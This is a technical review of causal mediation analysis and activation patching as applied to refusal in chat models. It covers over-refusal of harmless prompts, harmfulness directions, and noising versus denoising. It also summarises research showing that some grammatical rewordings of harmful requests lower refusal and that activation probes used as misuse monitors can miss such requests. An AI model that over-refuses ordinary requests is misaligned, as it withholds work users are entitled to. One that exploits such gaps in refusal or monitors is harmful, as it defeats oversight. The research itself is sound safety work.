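# Causal mediation analysis of refusal in language models: from prompt features to the refusal decision

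## What refusal is and which causes are in dispute

Refusal occurs when a chat model, a language model trained to follow instructions in conversation, declines to do what a user asks. Developers train models to refuse requests for help with violence, fraud and other harm. Causal mediation analysis is a method for finding the intermediate variables through which a cause affects an outcome. Researchers can use it to study what happens inside a model between processing the prompt and refusing.

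"How do I stop a Python process?" and "How do I kill a Python process?" both ask how to end a running program, and "kill" is the ordinary technical word for it. Some models answer the first question and refuse the second. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) paired "kill a Python process" with "kill a person" in a set of test prompts, and attributed refusals of harmless prompts to "lexical overfitting", an excessive sensitivity to certain words. In an example from *Think Before Refusal* (2025), a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama-2-7B answers the "kill" question with an apology and a statement that it cannot assist with illegal or harmful activities.

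The apology mentions harm, but that is weak evidence about the cause, because models learn such sentences as stock phrases. The word "kill" may have led the model to treat the request as harmful, or it may have set off a refusal even though the model registered the request as harmless. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey of causal methods for studying neural networks, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) raise the same question more generally, asking whether a refusal comes from an underlying concept of toxicity or from superficial correlates such as the mention of a demographic group. They expect a model that relies on the underlying concept to behave more reliably on new prompts.

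### The parts of a transformer

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. It converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The running vector at each token position is the residual stream. In the notation of Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, slightly simplified, each layer changes the vector x at a position in two steps:

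- x′ = x + Attn(x at this position and all earlier ones)
- x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

The attention step consists of several attention heads that work in parallel, each bringing information from earlier positions to the current one. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is the feed-forward part of the layer and works on one position at a time. Only attention moves information between positions, so the word "kill" can affect the start of the answer only through attention heads. Both steps add to the vector, so a researcher can measure or replace the contribution of a single head or MLP. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. The intermediate vectors that a model computes on a given prompt are called its activations.

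Software wraps the user's words in a chat template before passing them to a chat model. The template consists of special tokens that mark where the user's turn begins and ends and where the assistant's turn begins. The template tokens between the request and the answer are called post-instruction tokens. They are the same in every conversation, so if two conversations differ only in the request, any difference in activations at these tokens must come from the request. The model already has access to the whole request at its last word, but the post-instruction tokens add the information that the user has finished and a reply is due.

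### Directions and difference in means

An activation with several thousand numbers is a point in a space with several thousand dimensions. Many researchers suspect that models represent concepts as directions in this space: the further an activation lies along the direction for a concept, the more strongly that concept is present. To find such a direction, Arditi and colleagues used difference in means. They ran a model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the activations of each group at a given layer and post-instruction token, and subtracted one average from the other:

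r = mean activation on harmful instructions − mean activation on harmless instructions

Projecting a new activation onto r then gives its position along the direction. Arditi and colleagues repeated the subtraction at every layer and post-instruction token to get many candidate vectors, then selected the one that best controlled refusal when they removed or added it.

The subtraction keeps every average difference between the two groups. Harmful instructions from a safety benchmark and harmless ones from a general instruction set differ in vocabulary and phrasing as well as harmfulness, and the model refuses most of the first group and answers most of the second. The resulting vector could represent any of these differences or a mix of them.

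Other papers use different contrasts. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) subtracts activations on requests that the model accepts from activations on requests that it refuses. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) contrasts harmful with harmless instructions at the last token of the request, before the post-instruction tokens, and calls the result a harmfulness direction. The arithmetic is the same in all three cases, so a direction's name is hard to interpret without knowing which groups were contrasted and at which token position.

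### Harmfulness, surface features and the decision

A *harmfulness representation* is internal activity that tracks whether a request is harmful, regardless of its wording. For example, activity that rises equally for requests about killing a process and killing a person tracks the verb, not harmfulness, even if it separates harmful from harmless prompts in a dataset where only the harmful ones contain violent verbs.

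A *surface feature* is a property of wording or form that can vary while harmfulness stays the same, such as an alarming word, the grammatical mood of the sentence, or a template around the request. *Which Words a Model Fears* (Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, 2026) tested the influence of single words by inserting one unrelated harm word into otherwise unchanged requests. On 130 requests that eight recent open models had all answered, a harm word at the end raised the refusal rate by 10 to 49 percentage points, depending on the model. The effect persisted in Qwen3.5-4B even on prompts where, in a separate chat, it could nearly always pick out the inserted word as the one that did not belong.

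Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, trace this sensitivity to safety training. One of their harmful examples asks for help with a fake testimonial video. Training pairs the whole sentence with a refusal, so "create a video" and "Can you help me" can become associated with refusal along with the fraud. To test this, they removed the harmful content from harmful training requests and gave the harmless remainders to a Llama-3 model whose earlier safety training had been largely undone. The model refused 3.6% of them. After new safety training on a mixture of harmful and benign requests, it refused 71.4% of them, and 45.4% of looser rewrites that dropped some of the original details. Refusal fell with distance from the training text, which fits their account, but 45% is high for loose harmless paraphrases and suggests that the training also made the model more inclined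 to refuse in general.

The context around a request can also affect whether a model refuses. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), a model refused benign queries such as the Python question after seeing example replies that contained a refusal statement, but answered them when the examples gave only the reasons for refusing.

The *refusal decision* is the model's commitment to declining, made at or near the first token of its answer. It differs from the model's representation of harmfulness and from the text of the refusal. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of models that act by calling external software, separates these stages: a model may represent harm differently, map the same representation to a different decision, or reach the decision but fail to express it before the tool call runs.

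Reblitz-Richardson locates the decision at the template token where the prompt ends and the answer begins. Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, found similar timing in six Qwen models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Harmfulness could be read from the activations throughout the reasoning, but the MLPs contributed only weakly to refusal words until just before the first visible answer token, when their contribution jumped. The decision can remain unsettled until then. Reblitz-Richardson reports that the reasoning of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, can shift the model towards a refusal or away from one.

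### Four causal graphs

A causal graph is a set of variables joined by arrows from causes to effects. A mediator is a variable on a path between a cause and an effect. Mueller and colleagues point out that the full computation of a neural network is already a causal graph, but one far too large to interpret directly. The competing accounts of refusal reduce this graph to a few variables.

- **(a) Through harmfulness:** wording → harmfulness representation → refusal. The word "kill" raises the harmfulness representation, and that representation alone brings about the refusal. *Navigating the OverKill in Large Language Models* (2024) describes the Python case in these terms: the model perceives the question as unsafe and refuses.
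- **(b) Direct:** wording → refusal. The model may represent the Python question correctly as harmless, but that representation has no influence on whether it refuses.
- **(c) Both routes:** wording affects refusal through the harmfulness representation and also by a path that avoids it.
- **(d) Common cause:** an earlier internal variable drives the harmfulness representation and refusal along separate paths. A response to violent vocabulary in the early layers might do this. Harmfulness and refusal would then rise and fall together across prompts with no arrow between them.

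To tell the graphs apart, a researcher can hold the harmfulness representation fixed while changing the wording. The researcher runs the model on the "kill" question but overwrites the activations that carry harmfulness with their values from the "stop" question. The reverse experiment keeps the wording and changes only the harmfulness representation. The next section formally defines the effects these experiments measure.

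| Graph | Wording changes, harmfulness representation stays fixed | Harmfulness representation changes, wording stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Through harmfulness | Refusal does not change | Refusal changes |
| (b) Direct | Refusal changes as much as before | Refusal does not change |
| (c) Both routes | Some of the change usually remains | Refusal changes |
| (d) Common cause | Refusal changes as much as before | Refusal does not change |

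Graphs (b) and (d) have identical entries, so these two experiments cannot distinguish them. Doing so requires intervening on the suspected earlier variable. Under the common-cause graph, changing that variable should change both the harmfulness representation and refusal. The earlier variable might itself be a cruder representation of danger. Refusal would then still depend on something like harm, but not on the representation the researcher measured.

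Graph (c) does not show whether the effects of the two routes add up or whether each route needs the other. Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Mood Matters*, intervened on grammatical features and concluded that refusal depends on a conjunction of conditions, including harmful meaning and syntactic form. They found no evidence that the imperative form alone triggers refusal of everyday requests. If that is right, wording has a large effect on a request the model already registers as harmful and a small effect on a question about cooking.

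These predictions assume that the researcher has found the whole harmfulness representation and nothing else. If a second copy of the information remains elsewhere in the model, refusal will still respond to it and graph (a) will look like graph (c). The researcher can also overwrite too much. Activations that carry harmfulness probably carry some information about wording too, and replacing both can make a direct effect of wording look as if it were mediated by harmfulness.

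Two findings about over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, seem to favour different causal graphs, but both could be true. In three models, Zhao and colleagues found that refused harmless prompts were mostly closer to the average harmless prompt than to the average harmful one at the last token of the request. This is consistent with something other than perceived harm causing the refusals. Weng and colleagues, using different models and measures, found that over-refused prompts had higher harmfulness-recognition scores than harmless prompts that the models answered normally, which is consistent with misjudged harm causing the refusals. These findings are compatible because a prompt can lie on the harmless side of the midpoint between the two averages and still be nearer to that midpoint than most harmless prompts are. Neither comparison involves intervening on the harmfulness representation,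 so neither can show that it causes the refusals.

The graph may also differ between models. Reblitz-Richardson found that refusal in OLMo-3, an open model from the research institute Ai2, depended on a narrow harm signal, while refusal in Llama-3.1 appeared to draw on broader moral content. The evidence for Llama is weaker because only OLMo-3 received the full causal test.

### Why "harm or surface" is a false choice

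A model can infer the harm in a request only from its text, so all four graphs begin with wording. In the XSTest pair, replacing "a Python process" with "a person" changes both the wording and the harm, so a model that responds correctly to the difference is also responding to the change in wording.

Wording can also affect refusal through the harmfulness representation. If "kill" raises that representation higher than the Python question warrants, a surface feature has caused the refusal and graph (a) is still correct. Which properties of the prompt change refusal is therefore a separate question from how they change it. The word-insertion experiment of Zhang and colleagues clearly shows that a stray word can change refusal, but it doesn't by itself show whether the word raised the harmfulness representation, bypassed it, or did both.

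### Over-refusal, missed requests and monitors

The causal route from prompt to refusal decision affects how a model should be repaired. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a study of models' responses to encoded prompts, distinguishes a degraded harmfulness representation from an intact one that the model fails to use, a difference that refusal rates alone cannot show. The study argues that the first problem calls for more or better safety data, and the second for repair of the step that should use the representation.

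For over-refusal, the corresponding choice is between correcting the model's estimate of harm and weakening a direct link from words to refusal. Some fixes reduce over-refusal without showing which of these causes was responsible. Xue and colleagues replaced the general-purpose harmless requests in their safety training with harmless requests that resembled the harmful training data. The Llama-3 model's refusal rate dropped from 96% to 1% on school mathematics problems, and from almost 100% to 59% on a hard set of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts. Compliance with harmful requests rose somewhat, to as much as 8% on one benchmark, from about 1% before.

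The same question arises when models fail to refuse harmful requests. Klerings and colleagues rewrote harmful requests in several grammatical forms and found that all 16 models they tested refused some forms less reliably. A classifier trained on activations from the original form was about as accurate on the others, and they took this as a sign that recognition of harm was intact. But its accuracy was only around 70%, compared with 50% for guessing, so the test could have missed a moderate loss of recognition. They also found that imperative requests dominated three open training datasets, and that training on more varied syntax cut the worst-case rate of harmful compliance from 85% to 8%.

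Developers also read harmfulness from activations to monitor how people use their models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work behind the misuse monitors that Google has deployed in Gemini. These monitors are probes, small classifiers that take a model's activations as input. In tests on requests for help with cyberattacks, the best probes performed about as well as a separate language model acting as judge, and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. However, probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones.

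A probe can also learn surface features instead of harm. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that probes with over 98% accuracy on familiar kinds of data wrongly flagged 40 to 80% of the safe XSTest prompts. These error rates do not carry over directly to Google's probes, which had harder training data that included deliberately difficult harmless examples.

How much protection a probe adds depends on the causal graph, even if the probe reads harmfulness accurately. If prompts affect refusal only through the harmfulness representation, a harmful request that fails to raise the representation will get past both the model's refusal and the probe. If wording can also suppress refusal by a separate route, the representation may stay high when refusal fails, and the probe can catch the request. Zhao and colleagues built on that possibility with Latent Guard, a classifier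 that uses the model's own harmfulness representation to detect unsafe requests.

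## Causal mediation and activation patching: definitions and a worked example

Each experiment that distinguishes the four causal graphs measures a particular effect. Epidemiologists defined these effects long before anyone ran such experiments on language models, and their definitions carry over almost unchanged. However, one of the names has two meanings in the literature.

### Direct and indirect effects

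*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) gives the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which also affects the disease. The drug is the treatment, aspirin is the mediator and recovery is the outcome. The total effect is the difference in recovery between taking the drug and not taking it. The drug produces part of this difference by acting on the disease (the direct effect) and part by leading patients to take aspirin (the indirect effect).

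Comparing treated and untreated patients who took the same amount of aspirin can give a biased estimate of the drug's direct effect, as Robins and Greenland (1992) showed in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*. Suppose that sicker patients take more aspirin whether or not they get the drug. Among the patients who took aspirin, the untreated ones took it because they were sick, while many of the treated ones took it because of the drug. The untreated patients in the comparison are therefore sicker than the treated ones. Randomising the drug doesn't fix this. Robins and Greenland found that even a crossover trial, in which each patient spends one period on the drug and one off it, cannot separate the direct and indirect effects without special assumptions.

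Pearl distinguishes two kinds of direct effect. The controlled direct effect is the effect of the drug when every patient takes the same fixed dose of aspirin. The natural direct effect is its effect when each patient takes the amount of aspirin they would have taken without the drug. The two differ if, for example, a patient takes aspirin only when treated and the drug works for them only in combination with aspirin. The natural direct effect is then zero, because the patient would have taken no aspirin without the drug, but the controlled direct effect at a normal dose of aspirin is not zero.

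The indirect effect is harder to define, because holding a variable constant cannot block the direct path from drug to recovery. Pearl's solution is to withhold the drug but give the patient as much aspirin as they would have taken if they had received the drug. Any change in recovery must then come from the aspirin.

Let a stand for treatment and a′ for no treatment. Y(a) is the outcome under treatment, and M(a) is the value that the mediator takes under treatment. Y(a, M(a′)) is the outcome when the patient gets the treatment but the mediator has its untreated value. Pearl's two natural effects are then:

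- natural direct effect = Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′)
- natural indirect effect = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′)

Each formula contains a mixed outcome that combines one treatment with the mediator value from the other. Doctors can rarely observe such an outcome, because to learn how much aspirin an untreated patient would take on the drug, they have to give the patient the drug, and then they can no longer observe that patient untreated. Naimi (2014) reviews the dispute over natural effects in epidemiology and lists these "cross-world" counterfactuals, and the independence assumptions needed to estimate them, among the sources of confusion.

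### From patients to prompts

A language model doesn't have this problem, because a researcher can run it again on the same text and overwrite any activation during the run. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, used this to study gender bias, mainly in OpenAI's 2019 language model GPT-2. They gave the model "The nurse said that", and it assigned a probability of 3.1% to "he" as the next word and 22.4% to "she", a ratio of 0.14. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the ratio rose to 13.1.

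The change of word corresponds to the drug, and a neuron or attention head corresponds to aspirin. To measure the direct effect, Vig and colleagues changed "nurse" to "man" but kept the component at its "nurse" value. To measure the indirect effect, they kept "nurse" and set the component to its "man" value. The indirect effects were concentrated in few components. In the version of GPT-2 with 144 attention heads, intervening on 10 matched the effect of intervening on all of them.

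Activation patching means overwriting an activation in one run of a model with its value from another run. *PatchLens* (2026), an introduction to such methods for non-experts, describes the basic experiment as two prompts and three forward passes, where a forward pass is one run of the model over a prompt. The first two passes process the two prompts normally. The third processes one of the prompts again, with an activation copied from the other prompt's pass.

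Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, used pairs of this kind to study refusal. One of their pairs consists of "Instructions to plant a bomb" and "Instructions to plant a flower", which differ in a single token. Take the harmful prompt as a and the harmless one as a′. Let Y be the refusal logit difference, the model's score for first tokens that typically begin a refusal minus its score for first tokens that typically begin a compliant answer. (Other outcomes are possible, and the choice affects the results.) The experiment then has four steps:

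1. Run the model on the harmful prompt and save the mediator's value, M(a), and the outcome, Y(a).
2. Run the model on the harmless prompt and save M(a′) and Y(a′).
3. Run the model on the harmful prompt again, but replace the mediator's value with M(a′). The later layers compute their activations from the altered state, which gives Y(a, M(a′)). This is noising.
4. Run the model on the harmless prompt again, but replace the mediator's value with M(a). This gives Y(a′, M(a)) and is denoising.

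*PatchLens* counts three passes because it patches in one direction only. The terms "noising" and "denoising" come from calling one prompt clean and the other corrupted. The clean prompt produces the behaviour under study, so in refusal research it is the harmful one. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues used denoising. They patched each attention head's output from the bomb prompt into the run on the flower prompt, then measured whether the model's reply to the bomb prompt became more probable relative to its reply to the flower prompt.

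### A worked example

Suppose the mediator is a set of activations that a researcher believes to carry harmfulness, and the four runs give these invented outcomes:

| Prompt | Mediator value | Refusal logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Harmful | Y(a) = 4 |
| Harmless | Harmless | Y(a′) = −4 |
| Harmful | Harmless (noising) | Y(a, M(a′)) = 1 |
| Harmless | Harmful (denoising) | Y(a′, M(a)) = −2 |

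Positive values favour refusal. If a single token stood for refusal and another for compliance, a difference of 4 would make the refusal token about 55 times as likely as the compliance token, and a difference of −2 would make the compliance token about 7 times as likely as the refusal token. Five effects follow from the four outcomes:

| Effect | Definition | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect (TE) | Y(a) − Y(a′) | 4 − (−4) = 8 |
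| Natural indirect effect (NIE) | Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)) | 4 − 1 = 3 |
| Pure indirect effect (PIE) | Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′) | −2 − (−4) = 2 |
| Interaction (INT) | NIE − PIE | 3 − 2 = 1 |
| Pure direct effect (PDE) | Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′) | 1 − (−4) = 5 |

The names in the table follow *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) and differ from Pearl's. Pearl's natural indirect effect, whose definition Vig and colleagues also use, is the pure indirect effect in the table. Vaidyanathan and colleagues use NIE for the quantity that noising measures, because noising is more common in practice. The same quantity appears in epidemiology as the "total indirect effect", which Vansteelandt's *Mediation analysis* attributes to Robins and Greenland. It equals the total effect minus the natural direct effect, which here is 8 − 5 = 3.

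The total effect of 8 is the full difference that changing the prompt makes. The model is clearly more likely to refuse the harmful prompt than to answer it, and the reverse is true for the harmless prompt.

When the harmfulness mediator takes its harmless value on the harmful prompt, the outcome falls from 4 to 1, which gives the NIE of 3. The model still leans towards refusal at 1, so the refusal depends only partly on this mediator.

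The PIE of 2 is the effect of giving the mediator its value from the harmful prompt while everything else comes from the harmless prompt. The outcome rises from −4 to −2, which still favours answering, so changing these activations alone is not enough to make the model refuse.

The PDE of 5 is the effect of changing the prompt while the mediator stays at its harmless value. It includes every path that bypasses the chosen mediator, so it is not necessarily the effect of surface features alone. Those paths may carry the effect of an alarming word, a second copy of the harmfulness information, or both.

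The INT of 1 is the extra influence that the mediator has when the rest of the model is also processing the harmful prompt. Writing the outcome as an equation makes this easier to see. Let m be 1 if the mediator has its harmful value and 0 otherwise, and let b be the same for the bypass:

Y = −4 + 2m + 5b + 1mb

The coefficients are the PIE (2), the PDE (5) and the interaction (1), which add up to the total effect of 8. The interaction term is nonzero only when m and b are both 1. The PIE and the PDE alone add up to 7, because neither includes the interaction. Pearl showed that his direct and indirect effects always sum to the total in linear models, which have no interaction term.

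Anyone reporting how much of refusal is mediated by harmfulness therefore needs to say which effect they mean. In this example, noising gives 3/8 (about 38%) and denoising gives 2/8 (25%), and both are correct because they measure different effects.

The causal graphs in the previous section imply particular values for these effects. If wording affects refusal only through the harmfulness representation, NIE and PIE both equal the total effect of 8 and the PDE is zero. If wording acts directly, or if harmfulness and refusal merely share a common cause, NIE and PIE are both zero and the PDE is 8. The invented numbers fit a model in which wording affects refusal both directly and through the harmfulness representation, or one in which the researcher has captured only part of that representation.

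### When noising and denoising disagree

An interaction of 1 is small next to a total of 8, but interactions can be much larger. In an AND structure, for example, a model refuses only if the harmfulness mediator has its harmful value and the bypass also carries some condition, such as the request being in the imperative. In an OR structure, either one is enough for refusal.

| Structure | Noising outcome, Y(a, M(a′)) | Denoising outcome, Y(a′, M(a)) | NIE | PIE | INT |
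|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal needs both (AND) | −4 | −4 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Either is enough (OR) | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 | −8 |

In both rows the outcome is 4 on the harmful prompt and −4 on the harmless one. A researcher who used only denoising would conclude that the mediator in the AND structure has no effect, and one who used only noising would conclude the same about the mediator in the OR structure.

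*Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats Pearl and Mackenzie's medical example of an AND structure. A drug activates proteins in the body and then attacks the disease together with them. Neither the drug nor the activated proteins work alone, so the direct effect and Pearl's indirect effect are both zero, even though the treatment works.

Klerings and colleagues proposed that refusal requires both harmful meaning and a certain syntactic form, which would be an AND structure. If they are right, patching harmful meaning into a harmless prompt with the wrong form should have little effect, while removing harmful meaning from a refused prompt should have a large one.

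Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain that noising tests whether an activation is necessary to maintain a behaviour, while denoising tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. Neither result implies the other. Both results also depend on the pair of prompts, so an activation that is necessary for refusing one request may be unnecessary for refusing another.

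Results showing sufficiency are particularly easy to overinterpret in late layers. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. Restoring the neuron alone restores the answer because its value already reflects the head's output, while restoring the head alone does nothing if "Peace" is still missing. By the same reasoning, patching the whole residual stream at the last post-instruction token in a late layer should restore almost all of a refusal. The patch could simply carry over the refusal decision, so the result would be little evidence about whether harmfulness produced that decision.

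Some researchers replace an activation with zeros or with its average over a dataset. These ablations also test whether a component matters, but they do not use the component's value on a second prompt. Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that no input produces the averaged activation, so such an experiment defines neither a PIE nor an INT.

### The bypass and the recanting witness

Every component of a transformer has a bypass, because the component only adds its output to the residual stream and leaves the existing vector unchanged. For a single attention head, the bypass also includes the other heads in the same layer. Patching the head does not change any of these routes.

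This creates a difficulty that epidemiologists had already described. Suppose an early activation W responds to the word "bomb". W influences the harmfulness mediator M a few layers later, but it also bypasses M through the residual stream. Measuring only the effect through M requires W to have its "bomb" value where it feeds M and its "flower" value where it feeds the bypass. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl described this structure in 2005. It is called the recanting witness because W's value on one path contradicts its value on the other.

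An experiment that sets W to a single value cannot satisfy both requirements. Pearl's 2001 paper gives an example with the same structure, where an early variable influences both a later one and, by another path, the outcome. He noted that the effect along the first path cannot be estimated from ordinary data, even under assumptions that are enough to estimate the simpler direct and indirect effects.

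In a transformer, denoising meets the two requirements directly. The patched value M(a) was computed from the "bomb" value of W, while the bypass in the harmless run still carries the "flower" value. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that denoising therefore measures the effect that passes through M alone, the PIE. Noising measures PIE + INT. It also changes only M, but the bypass carries harmful values during the change, so the result includes any amount by which the bypass strengthens or weakens M's influence.

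Noising is still worth using, because an effect that appears only when the rest of the model is processing a harmful request is part of how the model refuses harmful requests. In *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, Ikram and VanderWeele (2015) make the equivalent point about medicine, where statisticians often treat this interaction as a nuisance. Researchers go wrong when they read the NIE as the contribution of the mediator alone.

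### What determines the size of the interaction

NIE and PIE both measure what happens when the mediator moves from its harmless value to its harmful one. They differ in where the bypass is at the time. INT is therefore the amount by which the mediator's effect changes as the bypass moves from harmless to harmful. Vaidyanathan and colleagues express this as

INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

where δ_M is the difference in the mediator's output between the two prompts, δ_B is the corresponding difference in the bypass, and H̄ is a matrix of second derivatives. The matrix describes how sharply the outcome curves as the residual stream changes, averaged over the region between the four runs. It follows that

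|INT| ≤ (size of δ_M) × (size of δ_B) × (greatest curvature in that region).

If the two prompts produce similar activations, the first two factors are small and so is the interaction. If the later layers are affine (a weighted sum plus a constant), the curvature is zero, so the interaction is zero however different the prompts are. The interaction is also zero whenever the contributions of the mediator and the bypass simply add.

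To check the role of distance, Vaidyanathan and colleagues took six attention heads in the smallest standard GPT-2 and moved each one gradually from its value on one prompt to its value on the other. The interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance, and its sign depended on the head.

They also examined artificial transformers, which researchers build by translating short programs into model weights and use to test interpretability methods. In 99 of 129 such models, the interaction was practically zero for every pair of component and input. Good results on these models therefore do not show that a method can handle the interactions that occur in a trained language model.

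In trained models, they ranked all attention heads by NIE and again by PIE, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical. In one task, indirect object identification, the model completes "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary". In another, the greater-than task, it completes a sentence about an event that lasted from one year to a later one.

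| Task and change between prompts | Model | Correlation of NIE and PIE rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement, one word changed between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| Indirect object, names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Greater-than, starting year changed | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| Indirect object, new names and no repeated name | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
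| Indirect object, new names and no repeated name | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Greater-than, starting year changed | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

The lowest correlations may exaggerate the disagreement. A rank correlation gives every head equal weight, and many heads have effects close to zero, so small fluctuations can reorder them without changing any important conclusion. But in GPT-2 small, the measures also disagreed about important heads. One head that copies the correct name into the answer had the highest PIE of all 144 heads, at 2.58, but an NIE of only 0.29. Other heads can compensate when this head is disrupted. An earlier head that helps detect the repeated name ranked 19th by PIE, at 0.02, but second by NIE, at 1.08.

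In the same circuit, heads that help only when others are active had positive interactions, and so did heads that push the model towards the wrong name. The sign of INT alone isn't enough to distinguish these two kinds of head, which also limits what the AND and OR labels can explain.

### Several mediators at once

Researchers usually score components one at a time and then treat the top-scoring ones as a group. For two components A and B, Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that the joint effect under noising is

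NIE(A and B together) = NIE(A) + NIE(B) + cross-interaction(A, B).

In the greater-than task, ablating one early MLP lowered the model's preference for a correct year by 0.374, and ablating another lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum. The two MLPs are partly redundant, so ablating either one has a larger effect when the other is already ablated. Larger groups have one such cross-interaction for every subset of two or more components, so ten attention heads have 1,013.

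Cross-interactions can produce seemingly paradoxical results. In the indirect-object task, replacing the outputs of all 144 heads in GPT-2 small lowered performance by 3.68, while replacing only the 26 heads of the known circuit lowered it by 4.75. The other heads helped the model while the circuit was intact, but pushed it towards the wrong name once the circuit was disabled.

Vig and colleagues had found a similar contrast between attention heads and neurons. For attention heads, the sum of the separate effects came within about 11% of the joint effect in every GPT-2 model they tested. For neurons in GPT-2 small, the separate effects summed to 4.0, while the joint effect was 112.3. Researchers therefore have to check additivity for each kind of mediator.

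The problem also arises outside neural networks. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators*, a statistical methods paper, notes that a common set of path-specific effects does not in general sum to the total effect. For refusal, if one head accounts for 30% of the total effect and another for 20%, the two together may account for much more or much less than half.

### Why loosely matched prompts are a hard case

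Vaidyanathan and colleagues did not test refusal, so applying their results to it is an inference. When the harmful and harmless requests come from unrelated datasets, their many differences besides harm also change the bypass, which makes δ_B large. A good harmfulness mediator should also respond strongly to the change in harm, which makes δ_M large. And if the model refuses once the evidence of harm passes some threshold, the outcome curves sharply near that threshold. All three factors in the bound would then be large, and noising and denoising could give very different results for the same mediator.

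Changing only one word reduces these differences but may not be enough. The greater-than prompts differ only in the last two digits of a year, yet the two rankings agreed poorly. The bound depends on the distance between activations, and changing one word can make that distance large, as swapping "bomb" and "flower" probably does.

Close matching also limits what patching can find. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching detects only components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. With "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", it finds components that distinguish the two politicians but misses those that detect that the answer should be a country. If the harmful and harmless requests are both imperatives, patching between them cannot reveal a component that detects the imperative, even if the model needs that component to refuse. Heimersheim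 and Nanda recommend narrow differences for exploring what a component does and a wider range of prompts for testing a completed hypothesis.

Measuring both NIE and PIE is a precaution that takes only one extra run per mediator and prompt pair. Looking at individual pairs also helps, because positive and negative interactions can cancel in an average. For 22 of the 26 heads in the indirect-object circuit, the standard deviation of the PIE across prompts exceeded the magnitude of its mean.

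### What rerunning the model can settle

In the aspirin example, a patient's health may affect both how much aspirin they take and their recovery. Unmeasured causes like this make mediation difficult to study in people. In a patching experiment, the researcher sets the mediator directly and knows the rest of the computation exactly. Vig and colleagues point out that researchers can observe the model's output on the same sentence under any intervention. Measuring the effect on a given pair of prompts therefore requires no assumption about unmeasured causes.

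This gives patching an advantage over a probe. Under the common-cause graph, a probe on the harmfulness representation will predict refusal well even though patching that representation will leave refusal unchanged.

Patching cannot establish what an activation represents. Copying M(a) from the bomb prompt into the flower prompt transfers everything the activation carries, which may include harm, the topic of explosives and the particular word. If the model then refuses, any of these could be responsible. Patching a smaller part of the activation narrows the possibilities, but it can also activate a route that the model does not normally use.

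Closer matching helps only up to a point, because changing the harm in a request always changes some of its wording. A second pair of prompts can help separate the effect of harm from that of wording. If a mediator value from "How do I kill a Python process?" raises refusal of the "stop" version as much as a value from a harmful request does, the mediator is probably responding to the verb. If only the value from the harmful request has this effect, harmfulness is the more plausible explanation, provided the result holds across many verbs and topics.

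## Measuring refusal and controlling an intervention

The previous section's worked example measured refusal as a single number, the refusal logit difference. Researchers also use other measures, and they must choose what to write into the model and at which positions and layers. Each choice can change which components appear to mediate refusal.

### The refusal logit difference

Calculating it requires one list of refusal tokens and one of compliance tokens. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, 2026) uses up to 40 phrases of each kind, such as "I must decline" and "Sure". The paper's text describes taking the highest-scoring token from each list, but its algorithm averages over each list. The two methods can give different results because the average includes openings that the model would hardly ever use.

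The size of the difference varies between prompt pairs, so researchers usually normalise it:

normalised effect = (Y with patch − Y without patch) / (Y on the other prompt − Y without patch)

A value of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it moved the outcome all the way to the other prompt's. In the worked example, the measure gives the same fractions of the total effect as before, 3/8 for noising and 2/8 for denoising. It can go below 0 or above 1. It becomes unreliable when the two prompts have similar outcomes, because the denominator is then close to zero.

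Heimersheim and Nanda recommend the logit difference over probability. Components add their outputs to the residual stream, and the logits are a nearly linear function of that sum, so a component's measured contribution depends little on the other components' outputs. But adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

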